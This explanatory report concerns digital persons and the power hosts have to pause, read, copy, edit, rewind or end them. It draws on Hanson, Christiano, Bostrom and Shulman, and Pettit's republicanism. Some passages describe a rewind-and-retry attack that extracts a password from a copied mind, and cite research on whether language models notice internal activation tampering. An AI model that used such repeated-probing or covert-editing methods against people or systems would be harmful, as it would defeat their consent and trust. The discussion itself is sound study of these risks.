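# Hardware Owners' Physical Power over Hosted Digital Persons

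## Digital persons and the machines that run them

A digital person is a mind that runs as software and has the moral standing of a person. Nobody has yet made one that everyone would accept as such, but economists, philosophers and computer scientists have written about digital persons for more than thirty years. They have mostly asked what would follow if digital persons existed, such as how many there would be, what they would earn and what rights they would need. A recurring problem in this literature is that whoever physically controls the computer running a digital person can pause, read, copy, change or end that person's mind. Slave owners could imprison or kill people, but could not read their memories or copy them.

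*Mind Uploading*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2014), describes two ways a digital person might be made from a living human. The brain could be replaced with artificial parts little by little, or it could be scanned and the result loaded into a computer. Engineers might also build a digital person with no human original. Most of the literature deals with the scanned brain, and in this report "emulation" means a digital person made by scanning a human brain and running a working model of it. The economist Robin Hanson shortens this to "em"; in his early work he wrote "upload".

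*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) explains how a computer could run a model of a person's brain without anyone understanding how brains think. Researchers would learn how the state of each small unit of the brain (a synapse, cell or cluster of cells) changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They would then record the state of every unit in a particular brain, along with all the connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the model of each unit were good enough, the computer would respond to inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as they understand the language it is written in.

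Hanson left open whether an emulation would feel anything, remarking only that it must act as if it does. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that a sufficiently faithful brain emulation would be conscious, and that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of. John Searle, whom they name as an opponent, denied that running the right program is enough for a mind. A reader who agrees with Searle can still follow the arguments about hosts and hardware, but will think them conditional, since on his view the machine contains nobody who could be wronged.

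### State, instance, snapshot

The computer scientist Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, writes a long-running program of this kind as a fixed circuit C that the computer applies over and over:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

The state S[t] is all the data needed to specify the person at step t and resume from there. The input is whatever reaches the person from outside, such as sights, sounds and messages, and the output is whatever the person says and does. At each step the circuit takes the current state and input and produces the next state. An instance is one running copy of the person, a single chain of these steps on some machine. A snapshot is a saved S[t].

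Loading the same snapshot onto two machines creates two instances, which are identical until their inputs differ. Loading last Tuesday's snapshot in place of today's state "rewinds" the person, who wakes up remembering nothing since Tuesday. Snapshots would probably be plentiful. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that ems could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes (minutes as the em experiences them). A snapshot also need not be stored as a file. Bostrom and Shulman, writing about present AI systems, point out that the final state can be recomputed exactly from the starting model, the random seeds and a record of every input.

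Ending an instance does not always end the person, because someone may hold a snapshot. But a stored snapshot does nothing and experiences nothing, and it runs again only if its holder chooses to run it.

### The parties to one machine

The phrase "the owner" of a digital person's computer can conflate several parties. Suppose an emulated bookkeeper runs on servers in a data centre. The hardware owner is an investment fund that holds legal title to the servers. The host is a separate company that operates the building, holds the keys and administrator passwords, and can cut the power. The cloud customer is an accounting firm that rents computing time by the hour and loads the bookkeeper onto the servers. It can start and stop what it has rented but cannot open the server cabinet.

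A chip's manufacturer may matter a great deal to a digital person's security without ever entering the building where the chip runs. In one of Christiano's schemes for protecting digital persons, each secure chip has its own cryptographic key, signed by the manufacturer, and the mind relies on that signature to know that the chip is genuine. A manufacturer that signed a fake chip's key would defeat the protection.

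The public authority can order any of the others to act. Bostrom and Shulman want it to have a direct role too. They argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers, because someone could create, imprison, mistreat or kill a digital mind entirely inside a computer without anyone outside knowing.

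One party can fill several of these roles. A company that owns and runs its own data centre is both hardware owner and host. The bookkeeper would be the cloud customer if she rented her own computing time out of her wages, and would be self-hosting if she owned the machine and kept physical control of it. A thief who steals a snapshot and runs it on a basement computer also becomes a host, though he has no title to the snapshot and perhaps none to the computer. Bostrom and Shulman compare that kind of software piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking.

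### Why live on someone else's machine?

In the comments under Christiano's post, a reader asked why digital people would not keep control of their own hardware, as humans mostly keep control of their own bodies. Christiano answered that keeping control was "plan A", but he guessed that most people would live in efficiently packed "cities" so that they could talk at a reasonable speed with the people they care about. He thought this would probably put them at the mercy of someone else's infrastructure, and he expected people to handle most of the resulting risk through trust rather than exotic cryptography.

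Faster minds have more reason to live in cities. Hanson's typical em is a "kilo-em", which runs at a thousand times human speed. A human reaction takes roughly a tenth of a second, so a kilo-em's takes a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip to a point 15 kilometres away, which is also the greatest distance at which Hanson thinks kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality. A kilo-em with a private computer in a remote cabin would find every conversation full of pauses. Dense hardware also runs hot, and Hanson imagines cooling pipes taking up about half the volume of an em city, which would be hard for households to arrange separately. Since ems change speed by changing hardware, many would also have reason to rent hardware.

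Humans can also depend on machines that others control. A hospital can let a patient on a ventilator die by cutting the power, but a hardware owner can also read a digital person's thoughts, restore the person to last week's state, or put a copy to work elsewhere. Interfering with a human body also tends to leave marks, whereas Hanson noted in 1994 that someone could torture an upload without leaving any direct physical evidence. Digital persons do have some advantages over humans. They can travel by sending data, and those with a recent backup in safe hands can survive the destruction of the machine that runs them.

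### Hanson's emulation economy

Much of the debate about power over digital persons uses a scenario that Hanson introduced in 1994 and developed in *The Age of Em*. He assumes that emulations are cheap to make, then applies standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences, usually with competitive markets and little regulation. The scenario depends mainly on four premises.

Digital persons can be copied cheaply. Anyone with a digital person's saved state and blank hardware can produce another adult worker with the original's skills and memories. An employer who wants a million trained bookkeepers pays to train one and then pays for a million machines.

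Running cost rises in proportion to speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. An hour of clock time therefore costs roughly a·s + m, where s is speed relative to a human, a is the hourly price of computing at human speed and m is the hourly price of the memory that holds the mind. Dividing by s gives the cost of an hour as the em experiences it, a + m/s. While computing is the main expense, this cost is nearly the same at any speed, and Hanson thinks that this holds up to at least a million times faster or slower than a human. At very low speeds memory becomes the main expense and slowing down further saves little, so slow retirement is very cheap but not free.

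The premise about wages follows from the two about cost. In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is deciding whether to let someone pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, and she might agree even if the copy started out in debt for its own brain and body. Because each new copy competes with the others, pay for contract lawyers falls to the lowest wage that any such lawyer will accept, and lawyers who want more lose their work. Only a few uploads need to think as she does, as long as there are too many of them to collude. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes the same process from the hardware side, with employers and investors making more copies until the rising price of computing meets the falling wage.

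Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would settle at the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. With many copies, the training share approaches zero. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates that almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once people have scanned about a thousand humans who compete for jobs and found about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. Poverty at these wages need not bring hunger, pain or sickness, but an em would spend a large part of its earnings on rent, power and cooling, and one that ran out of money would face what Hanson in 1994 called being "evicted" from its brain and body.

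The remaining premise concerns short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs". An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires by the end of that day. Many spur tasks take about one subjective hour. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever they would have learned is lost, and that they do most of the work in the em economy. Shulman explains why an employer would want them. Human productivity varies with fatigue, boredom and distraction, and people produce nothing while asleep. An employer could save an em's state when it is most alert, start a fresh copy from that snapshot for each short task, then delete the copy and reuse its hardware for the next one.

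Hanson thinks most spurs would not mind being ended, and would see it as choosing not to remember part of themselves, like an evening lost to drink. He also expects selection to favour this attitude, because ems who dread deletion would make fewer copies and ems who accept it would come to fill the economy. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that the person dies. As Shulman notes, the survey did not ask about copies running side by side. Even if Hanson's prediction about attitudes is right, it does not settle whether deletion harms anyone, and Bostrom and Shulman warn of an unusually compliant individual whose copies form "an enormous exploited underclass".

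The scenario has weak points as a forecast. Hanson says that strong global coordination could restrain copying, though only with surveillance that would be hard to manage. He also assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities, which keeps em labour in demand. But as of 2026, AI agents are running neuroscience experiments and no human emulation appears close. If other AI can do the bookkeeping for less, nobody needs to hire an emulated bookkeeper. The scenario is still useful for thinking about power, because it describes workers who are easy to copy and who spend most of their income on the machines that run them.

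### How the worry developed

In 1994 Hanson worried mainly about theft. He warned that pirates who got hold of even one copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into working in secret. He expected uploads to protect themselves with artificial skulls that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, published the same year, scanned people live as software, and the rich run faster than the poor, who can afford only cheaper computing. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap whose estimates suggested that emulation might be feasible by mid-century. Shulman's 2010 paper shifted attention from theft to deletion as an ordinary business practice, and to groups of copies who would accept deletion for the sake of the group. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* described a whole society built around that practice.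 He acknowledged that em slavery was possible but thought low wages would remove most of the profit, a claim critics have argued over since.

qntm's 2021 short story "Lena" is written as an encyclopaedia entry on the first human brain image that a computer could run. The man whose brain was scanned loses control of the image, and strangers run vast numbers of copies for routine work. In his post the same year, Christiano cited the story and asked what a digital person could do if an adversary already had the code. Bostrom and Shulman, who began drafting their propositions in 2020, considered the state both as a protector of digital minds and as another party with access to the machine.

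### How things stand in late 2026

Work on whole adult brains has got furthest with the fruit fly. In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium of neurobiologists, computer scientists and volunteers, published the wiring diagram (or connectome) of an adult female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simple model of those neurons driving a simulated body that walks and grooms, but the model cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The first complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, made by a global team, followed in September (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts it at 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists soon had versions of it playing video games,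 but the neuroscientist Mineault examined them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A connectome gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strengths and delays or the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers have to guess or fit those. They also cannot check a model against a complete record of the living brain, because no method yet captures every spike of more than 90 percent of an organism's neurons at once (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

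No one has emulated a human brain, and work on mammals is well short of emulation. *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (December 2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the start-up Exin connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to a live mouse for three nights. The AI chose sights and sounds, predicted the animal's response, and corrected its model after each trial, 2,185 times on the third night alone. The result is a "digital twin", a model that predicts behaviour and brain signals but is not an emulation. Exin's chief executive concedes that predicting single events and responses to new stimuli remains hard. Stanford researchers plan a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they still have five years of data to collect and that the project's feasibility is in question.

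People disagree about whether any current AI system has moral standing. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the criteria for both consciousness and moral status are disputed, and that many popular accounts are compatible with some existing systems having a little of each. Their examples included GPT-3, which is far weaker than the systems of 2026, but better performance does not by itself settle which criteria are right. Developers already routinely copy, alter and shut down these systems, and Bostrom and Shulman say that current training methods would be extremely unethical if used on humans. They recommend storing enough data to reconstruct the most advanced systems later, and suggest spending about 0.1 percent of the running budget on it.

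## What control of the machine allows: pausing, reading, copying, editing and ending a mind

A host can pause, read, copy, edit or end a digital person without the person's cooperation. Each of these acts on the loop in which the circuit C turns one state of the person into the next. Data centre administrators already do most of this to ordinary software. With a command or two they can freeze a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others), save its memory to disk, start it on another server or delete it. The same commands would work on the emulated bookkeeper from the earlier example if that memory held her.

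### Pausing and speed

To pause the bookkeeper, the host stops applying the circuit and keeps her latest state. This requires administrator access but no knowledge of brains. She does not experience the gap, because the machine is computing nothing, and when it resumes, her next thought follows directly from her last. She can find out only from the outside world, for example from a clock that has jumped forward or a client who asks where she was. Resuming restores her mind exactly, but she may have missed deadlines during the pause.

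A host can slow her to a tenth of her former speed by pausing her for nine-tenths of every second, but running her faster takes faster hardware. In Gizmodo's account of Anders Sandberg's thinking about emulations, this control over speed raises the question of "time-rate rights", meaning whether an emulation is entitled to live in real time so that it can deal properly with people outside the computer. Speeding a mind up can hurt it too. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If so, a host that isolated the bookkeeper for eight hours at a thousand times human speed would make her experience about eleven months alone.

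### Reading

Anyone with administrator access can save the bookkeeper's raw state without changing it, so she cannot notice. She also cannot make the host forget what it has learned.

The host can easily follow what she sees, hears and says, because it passes through the host's machine in formats that engineers chose. Her unspoken thoughts are harder to work out from the state. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes inferring a brain's function from its structure as an unsolved problem, and a model can look convincing even if its makers haven't solved it. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team trained a network based on a roundworm's connectome to move a simulated fruit fly's body. A simulated fly's lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that its makers understand fly wiring.

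Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks, but he does expect some mind-reading. One em could read the surface of another's mind by putting areas of its own brain into the same activation states as the matching areas of the other's. This method needs a mind to interpret those states, and the host could use a copy of the bookkeeper herself.

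Hanson's assumption seems safest for the first years of emulation. Neuroscientists work with partial recordings of living brains, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters, so researchers need to change particular parts of a brain and observe the effects. The host of a running emulation could record every variable at every step. It could also rerun the emulation from the same snapshot with one variable changed and compare the results, as often as it could pay for the computing time.

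A host that cannot decode thoughts can also use a convincing pretext to get a copy of the bookkeeper to talk, which requires no neuroscience. It can start the copy, tell her that her lawyer is on the line, listen to what she says, and delete her.

### Copying

To read or copy a mind's whole state, a host first saves every byte of it, which produces a snapshot. A full copy must also be runnable, which requires a compatible machine and the circuit C. Copying takes ordinary system administration skills, and the original feels nothing. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes a 2014 paper by Sandberg that counts illicit copying among the violations an emulation could not detect.

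A host can delete the copies it knows about, but whoever keeps the records cannot check that none remain. Deleting a copy that has already run may also wrong it, depending on whether ending a copy is a death (discussed in a later section). Hanson expects most ems to fear "mind-theft", which could lead to torture, slavery and exposed secrets. He also expects ems to want reliable records of their own copying history, though these would miss any copy that nobody recorded.

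### Editing

Editing means changing the person's state, or the rule that updates it, other than by running the mind. An owner can easily overwrite part of the state with random numbers, which would probably injure her, but making her more obedient while leaving her bookkeeping skills intact requires knowing which numbers to change.

Hanson assumes that people would know how to make only a limited set of tweaks to an emulated mind, or em. Bostrom and Shulman expect electronic interventions that directly reprogram a digital mind's goals and reward systems. The disagreement is partly about which technology comes first. Bostrom and Shulman picture an era of advanced AI, which could supply the neuroscience, whereas Hanson's ems arrive before other AI is that capable.

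A host might also be able to change a mind substantially by trial and error. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. When overseers dislike a pattern in her thinking, an automated process adjusts her parameters until the pattern disappears and her useful abilities remain. OpenMind then erases her memory, tests her again and repeats the process for about ten million subjective years, which take just under two years of clock time. She ends up with the company's values, which feel authentic to her, and an aversion to reflecting on them. This thought experiment is not evidence that such a search would succeed. But the search doesn't require anyone to understand Emma's brain in detail, and a host that can copy and rewind a mind could attempt it.

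#### Would the mind notice an edit?

The nearest available evidence comes from language models. Researchers can alter a model's internal activity without changing its input text, then ask the model whether anything happened. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) took a pattern of internal activity that earlier work had associated with pain, added it to several openly available models while they did neutral tasks, and asked them what had changed. The largest model named pain in none of 2,880 trials, but the pattern still affected its choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials with the pain pattern, compared with 16 to 29 percent with a sadness pattern. A simple external classifier trained on the model's internal activity distinguished the two patterns almost perfectly.

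In other experiments, models have had more success detecting alterations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked which one it was. Early in training, their classifier found the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of pretraining the model was right 89.6 percent of the time, but only 37.7 percent when the researchers made the alteration a few layers deeper. The prompt also warned the model that something might be altered, which a host would be unlikely to do.

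According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed an artificially inserted concept about 20 percent of the time, with almost no false alarms. It also cites work in which light extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5 percent in other models. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel doubt that success on such tests shows introspection. They added trials in which only the text of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept, and four models often mistook these for internal tampering. The models seemed able to tell that something was unusual, but not where it came from.

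An emulated human brain is a different kind of system, and a person may notice a sudden change of mood. But Singh and colleagues also cite a long line of psychological research in which people invent explanations for their own behaviour. A bookkeeper who woke up keener on overtime after an edit might well attribute it to a good night's sleep. The training results suggest that a mind may be able to learn to notice edits, but the host controls the training and can rewind her to a point before she became suspicious.

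Undoing an edit requires an earlier snapshot, and restoring one removes everything the person has learned since. Bostrom and Shulman warn that new motives can also leave her unwilling to go back. They suggest letting her earlier saved state observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. This would help against her own rash choices, or against an employer's if the host were independent of the employer. But a host that wanted the edit could refuse to run the earlier state.

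### Ending

The host can end an instance by stopping it and erasing its state. This takes no more skill than pausing it, and the person cannot notice if it happens between two steps of the computation. Ending the person completely is harder, because every snapshot of her must be erased too. If she archives herself every five subjective minutes, as Hanson thinks ems could afford to do, she adds 288 snapshots every subjective day, and other hosts may hold some of them.

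Whether a mind's ending can be undone therefore depends on what survives elsewhere. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg speaks of "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored without the memories it formed after its last backup. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson argues that deleting an emulation with surviving copies seems at worst like property damage, while deleting the last copy should count as murder, because it deprives society of a unique and irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience. On this view, a host might not know which it was doing, since it may not know whether anyone else holds a copy.

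### Rewinding and asking again

Rewinding combines copying and ending. The host saves a snapshot, lets the bookkeeper run, stops her and reloads the snapshot. She has no memory of the time in between and can learn of it only from traces elsewhere, such as a letter she wrote. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind finds that Emma is most productive at many bureaucratic tasks when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation, so it keeps returning her to similar states.

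Rewinding also lets a host ask the same question many times. *Secure homes for digital people* describes an attacker who exposes one snapshot to a billion different inputs until one of them gets the desired response. Suppose the bookkeeper knows the password to a client's account, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance that she would reveal it in any one conversation. If each attempt is independent, the chance that she reveals it at least once in n attempts is

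1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

where p is the chance in a single attempt. With p at one in a million, a million attempts give 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. Three million give 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 percent. The host reaches even odds after roughly 693,000.

If the circuit is deterministic, the same snapshot given the same input always produces the same refusal. The host therefore has to vary the wording, the caller's voice or the hour on the clock, and p becomes the share of these variations that would work. Treating the attempts as independent probably understates the risk to the bookkeeper, because a host that studies its failures can improve its next attempt. But if only one approach in a billion would work, a million random attempts would have about a 0.1 percent chance of at least one success, and if no approach would work, repetition would not help.

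At ten subjective minutes per conversation, a million attempts take about nineteen subjective years of computing. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would finish in ten minutes. In Hanson's economy, where wages sit close to the cost of hardware, this would cost very roughly nineteen years of an em's pay, so the attack makes sense only for a secret worth more than that. It works better for something the host needs only once, such as a password or a signature, than for a job that depends on her staying willing for years. The instance that gives in remembers a single conversation, and the host can delete the others. A judge could learn very little from a recording of her agreement without also knowing how many times the host had asked.

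Copying makes this easier still. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, and then use it on the whole "clan", meaning every copy of the same original. An input that worked on one snapshot will work on every instance started from that snapshot and given the same input. If an employer starts ten thousand bookkeepers each working day from one well-rested snapshot, a phrase that works on one of them would therefore work on all of them. Copies that have lived apart for years will have diverged, so an attack may need adjusting for each. But Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, and a weakness shared within even one of these could affect many workers.

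### Controlling the surroundings and refusing to let a mind stop

Everything that reaches the bookkeeper from outside comes through the host's machine, so the host can alter or invent what she sees, including the messages she thinks are from friends. Doing this takes skills closer to game design and forgery than to neuroscience. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, compare someone running a simulated world to a god, who can cause disasters in it, resurrect its dead and return it to a "save point". They conclude that such a person would also have a god's obligations, probably including a duty to prevent needless suffering.

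Hanson imagines ems agreeing to be placed sometimes in simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. Because any unusual situation might be a test, ems become especially loyal and reliable in such situations. This depends on the ems knowing that tests happen, so an employer benefits from its control over their surroundings even on days when it runs no tests.

Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes the most extreme case. In it, a community of digital people forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals basic rights. The government's leader then gains access to the code of the virtual world, or uses robots to alter the server, and makes certain facts permanent, such as who is in power. If one of those facts is about to change, the world either prevents it or resets itself and everyone in it to an earlier state.

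A server's owner could block a forbidden event, such as a particular vote result, by having software restore an earlier snapshot of the environment and all its inhabitants whenever the event occurred. The software would have to recognise the event, but it wouldn't need to understand anyone's thoughts. It would also have to change something at each reset, because the same state with the same inputs would lead to the same vote. The inhabitants would not remember the votes that were undone, and without outside contact they would have no evidence of them. Someone outside could still destroy or hack the server, though Karnofsky notes that after a long period of space settlement it might be light-years from anyone who cared to. He adds that people could use the same mechanism to make sure that no dictator ever took power.

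A mind inside a computer also cannot stop itself unless the machine carries out its request. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano's ideal is that a digital person can, among other things, pause for as long as she wants, or permanently. Hanson thinks ems would usually have a right to suicide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express a desire to leave their current circumstances. Letting a mind express that desire requires less of the host than acting on it. A host that wants the bookkeeper to continue can ignore her request, edit her to remove the wish, or let her stop and then restart her from a snapshot taken this morning, before she had decided.

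### Ability, permission and practical control

The discussion so far has covered what a host can physically do. Whether the law permits it and whether the host can get the result it wants are separate questions. The parties with some power over the bookkeeper differ in all three respects.

The company that operates the data centre can pause, read, copy, edit or end her running instance. Its contract with the accounting firm may forbid it to read or copy her, and a statute might forbid more. Its practical control is also limited. If the firm keeps a snapshot with another provider, the operator can end the instance but cannot stop the firm from restarting her. If the operator has no tools for decoding brain states, it can save her thoughts but cannot learn what they are.

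A thief who steals a snapshot has no permission to use it, but he may have more practical control over that copy than the operator ever had over the original, because he answers to no customer. Encryption might stop him, as a later section explains. He cannot pause, edit or end the original, but he can experiment on the copy and then try on the original whatever worked.

A court may be entitled to authorise or forbid the use of any of the five powers, but it usually doesn't control the machine and depends on someone else to comply. It can order the deletion of every copy, but people can delete only the copies they can find.

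The law may also give digital people little protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that by default they will have no legally protected rights. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a rule that lets server owners run anything on their servers, including digital copies of anyone.

Better law would help only where somebody could enforce it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation looks comparatively safe if property rights in computing time are enforceable, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. They are concerned with states, but an individual has the same problem. A right not to be copied protects the bookkeeper less if anyone competent can break into the machine she runs on.

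### Hard cases

A power cut can pause, rewind or end a mind, depending on what data survives. If the bookkeeper's state is in storage that survives without electricity, she resumes where she stopped. If only the last archive survives, she loses up to five subjective minutes, which is three-tenths of a second of real time for an em running at a thousand times human speed. If neither survives, she is gone. Nobody chose to do any of this to her, although the host did choose whether to buy a backup generator. The five powers therefore describe what can happen to a mind without settling whether anyone is to blame.

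A routine backup is a copy that nobody runs, and most digital people would probably want one. Whoever holds it can also rewind the person or start a second instance of her. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, with a person less vulnerable if more independent parties could supply what she needs. By that measure, leaving snapshots with five hosts makes the bookkeeper less vulnerable, since any of them could restore her. But each of the five could also run her in secret, so no number of hosts minimizes both that risk and the risk that she is ended.

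A software update may replace the circuit that acts on her state without changing the state itself. If the new version computes exactly the same next state in every case, the host has not edited her. If it rounds numbers more coarsely to save money, every step would differ slightly from what it would have been, and the differences might grow. The host could run the old and new versions from one snapshot with the same inputs and compare them, although this means creating extra instances of her. The host would then need to decide how much difference is too much. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful one requires. An engineer might therefore be unable to tell whether an update was maintenance or an edit.

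Moving a mind to another machine means pausing it, copying its state, starting the copy and erasing the original. Bostrom and Shulman think this kind of "teleportation" can preserve what matters in survival and need not be objectionable if the person consents. She has to trust the old host to erase the original, because she cannot see from the new machine whether it did. If the host kept her state, it has copied her rather than moved her.

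Finally, suppose a host pauses the bookkeeper for a year and she does not notice. A test of her state alone would find no change, but her friends have lived a year without her, or a thousand years if they run at a thousand times human speed. Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. Even at one doubling a month, it would be about four thousand times larger when she resumed, and her training would probably be worthless. Hiding the lost year from her would take much more work than pausing her, since the host would have to forge every clock, news report and message that reached her from then on.

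## Whether unused power already wrongs a digital person

A host could have the power to pause, read, copy, edit and end a digital person without ever using it. Suppose the company running the emulated bookkeeper's servers has never paused her without asking or looked at her memories, and its managers would be appalled at the thought of editing her. On a view that the philosopher Philip Pettit revived in *Republicanism* (1997) and refined in *On the People's Terms* (2012), she is already unfree because her good treatment depends on the company's choice. Many people would instead say that she has no complaint unless the company starts treating her worse.

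The view is called "republican" after the Roman republic, whose writers contrasted the free citizen with the slave and considered a slave unfree no matter how much the master allowed. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it.

### Interference, risk and dependence

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates the choice if it could interfere more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. An agent dominates a person, and not just one choice, only if its power reaches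 that person's "basic liberties", such as managing their own affairs, communicating, moving home and making contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which Pettit calls the eyeball test.

A host has power over all of these liberties, because the bookkeeper's messages, contracts and movements all pass through its machine. But the definition fits some of the five powers better than others. Pausing and ending remove options. Secret reading seems to leave every option in place, though Pettit's idea of replacement may cover it, since thinking in private and thinking while being recorded are different options to anyone who cares about the difference. Editing is harder to fit, because it can change the person choosing without changing her options. Even if an edit made the bookkeeper fearless towards her host, she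 would still fail the eyeball test, which depends on whether she has good reason for fear.

Risk and dependence are both different from domination. A flood might destroy the data centre, but nobody decides whether it comes. In an example of Pettit's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. She depends on Bob, but he answers to her for how he uses them. A digital person might similarly ask a friend to pause her whenever she works for two days without rest. If she could withdraw the request, the friend would have power over her without dominating her.

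### The argument from the kindly master

The standard republican example is a group of slaves whose master could whip them whenever he liked but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is only the absence of interference, they have a good deal of freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. Republicans find this absurd, and they quote Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated."

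With a host in place of the master, the argument runs:

1. The host can use the five powers over the hosted person at will.
2. Nothing the hosted person can do checks the host.
3. Being subject to unchecked power is itself a loss of freedom, even if nobody uses the power.
4. So a hosted person is unfree, however well the host treats her.

The argument as written has a gap, because a court might restrain the bookkeeper's host even if she can't. The second premise therefore has to rule out checks by anyone, not only by her.

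The conclusion also leaves open who has wronged the bookkeeper. Pettit thinks domination always gives grounds for complaint but doesn't always have a culprit. Her complaint may be against the state, which could have passed a law limiting the host's power but didn't. A company that bought servers, took in digital tenants and treated them decently may deserve no blame. On this reading, the host's unused power does wrong her, but those who left it unchecked may be responsible.

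### Can the host act at will?

Pettit requires a dominating agent to know that it has the power to interfere. A cloud company that believes it is running payroll software knows that it can stop the program, but not that stopping it would interfere with anyone. On a strict reading, the company does not dominate the bookkeeper until it learns that she is a person. This result is uncomfortable because the company's ignorance would not stop it from deleting her.

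A careful company might require two administrators to approve any pause. That rule checks each administrator, but the company can rewrite it. Pettit counts companies as agents that can dominate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he holds that self-restraint does not reduce domination unless it disables the powerful party as a deep-seated neurosis would. Otherwise, something outside that party has to remove the option or penalize its use.

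The bookkeeper has some ways to resist her host. She can refuse to work, and Pettit lists strikes among the ways people protect themselves. He also allows that fear of disgrace can sometimes restrain the powerful without help from the law, and she could complain publicly and drive away her host's customers. But the host can restart her from a snapshot that predates the quarrel, and it carries her messages, so it could block them. These checks therefore work only if the host allows them or if she has allies outside who notice when something is wrong.

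### Does only the probability matter?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the third premise. They define freedom as the absence of interference, and argue that a power reduces someone's freedom only in proportion to the probability that its holder would use it. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain how this view accounts for many of the republican examples. Carter and Kramer consider which combinations of actions a person could perform, and weight each possible interference by how likely it would be if she tried. Suppose the host would probably switch the bookkeeper off if she published a complaint. Then she is not free both to complain and to keep running next month, even if she never complains and the host never switches her off. Likewise, a slave who stays out of trouble by humouring his master has lost every course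 of action that begins with annoying him.

The remaining case is a host that would almost certainly never interfere, whatever its bookkeeper did. Republicans call her unfree, while liberals such as Carter call her largely free and doubt that many such hosts exist. Pettit replies that she has reason to be concerned both about the chance of interference, which shrinks as the host becomes kinder, and about being under someone's power, which she is however small that chance is. Republicans aim to make the master "less of a master" rather than a better one. This reply clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because someone who thinks the slaves of a harmless master are fairly free has no reason to accept the second concern.

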